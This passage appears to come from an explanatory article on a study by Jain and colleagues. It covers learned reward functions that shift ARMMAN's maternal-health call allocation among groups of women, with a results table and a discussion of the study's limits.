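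| Calls moved toward | Increase in calls | Increase in listening |
|---|---|---|
| Women who don't speak Marathi | 16% | 0.4% |
| Women with less education | 25% | 0.4% |
| Women who don't own their phone | 54% | 1% |
| Women who respond more to calls | 260% | 11% |

The increase in calls mainly shows that the system follows instructions, and doesn't show that the instructions serve the women better. The simulation also relies on transition probabilities estimated from the same ten weeks of records.

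The learned rewards can also lead to results that differ from what the manager requested. In a version that tracked three weeks of listening, the manager asked for fewer calls to several groups, including women who had listened in the first two weeks but not in the last, but calls to those women went up. Jain and colleagues explain that without a call such a woman may soon reach a state the manager wanted to prevent. This may be a sensible inference about the manager's goal or a misreading of it, and only the manager can say which. ARMMAN had not yet deployed the learned rewards when the study was published.
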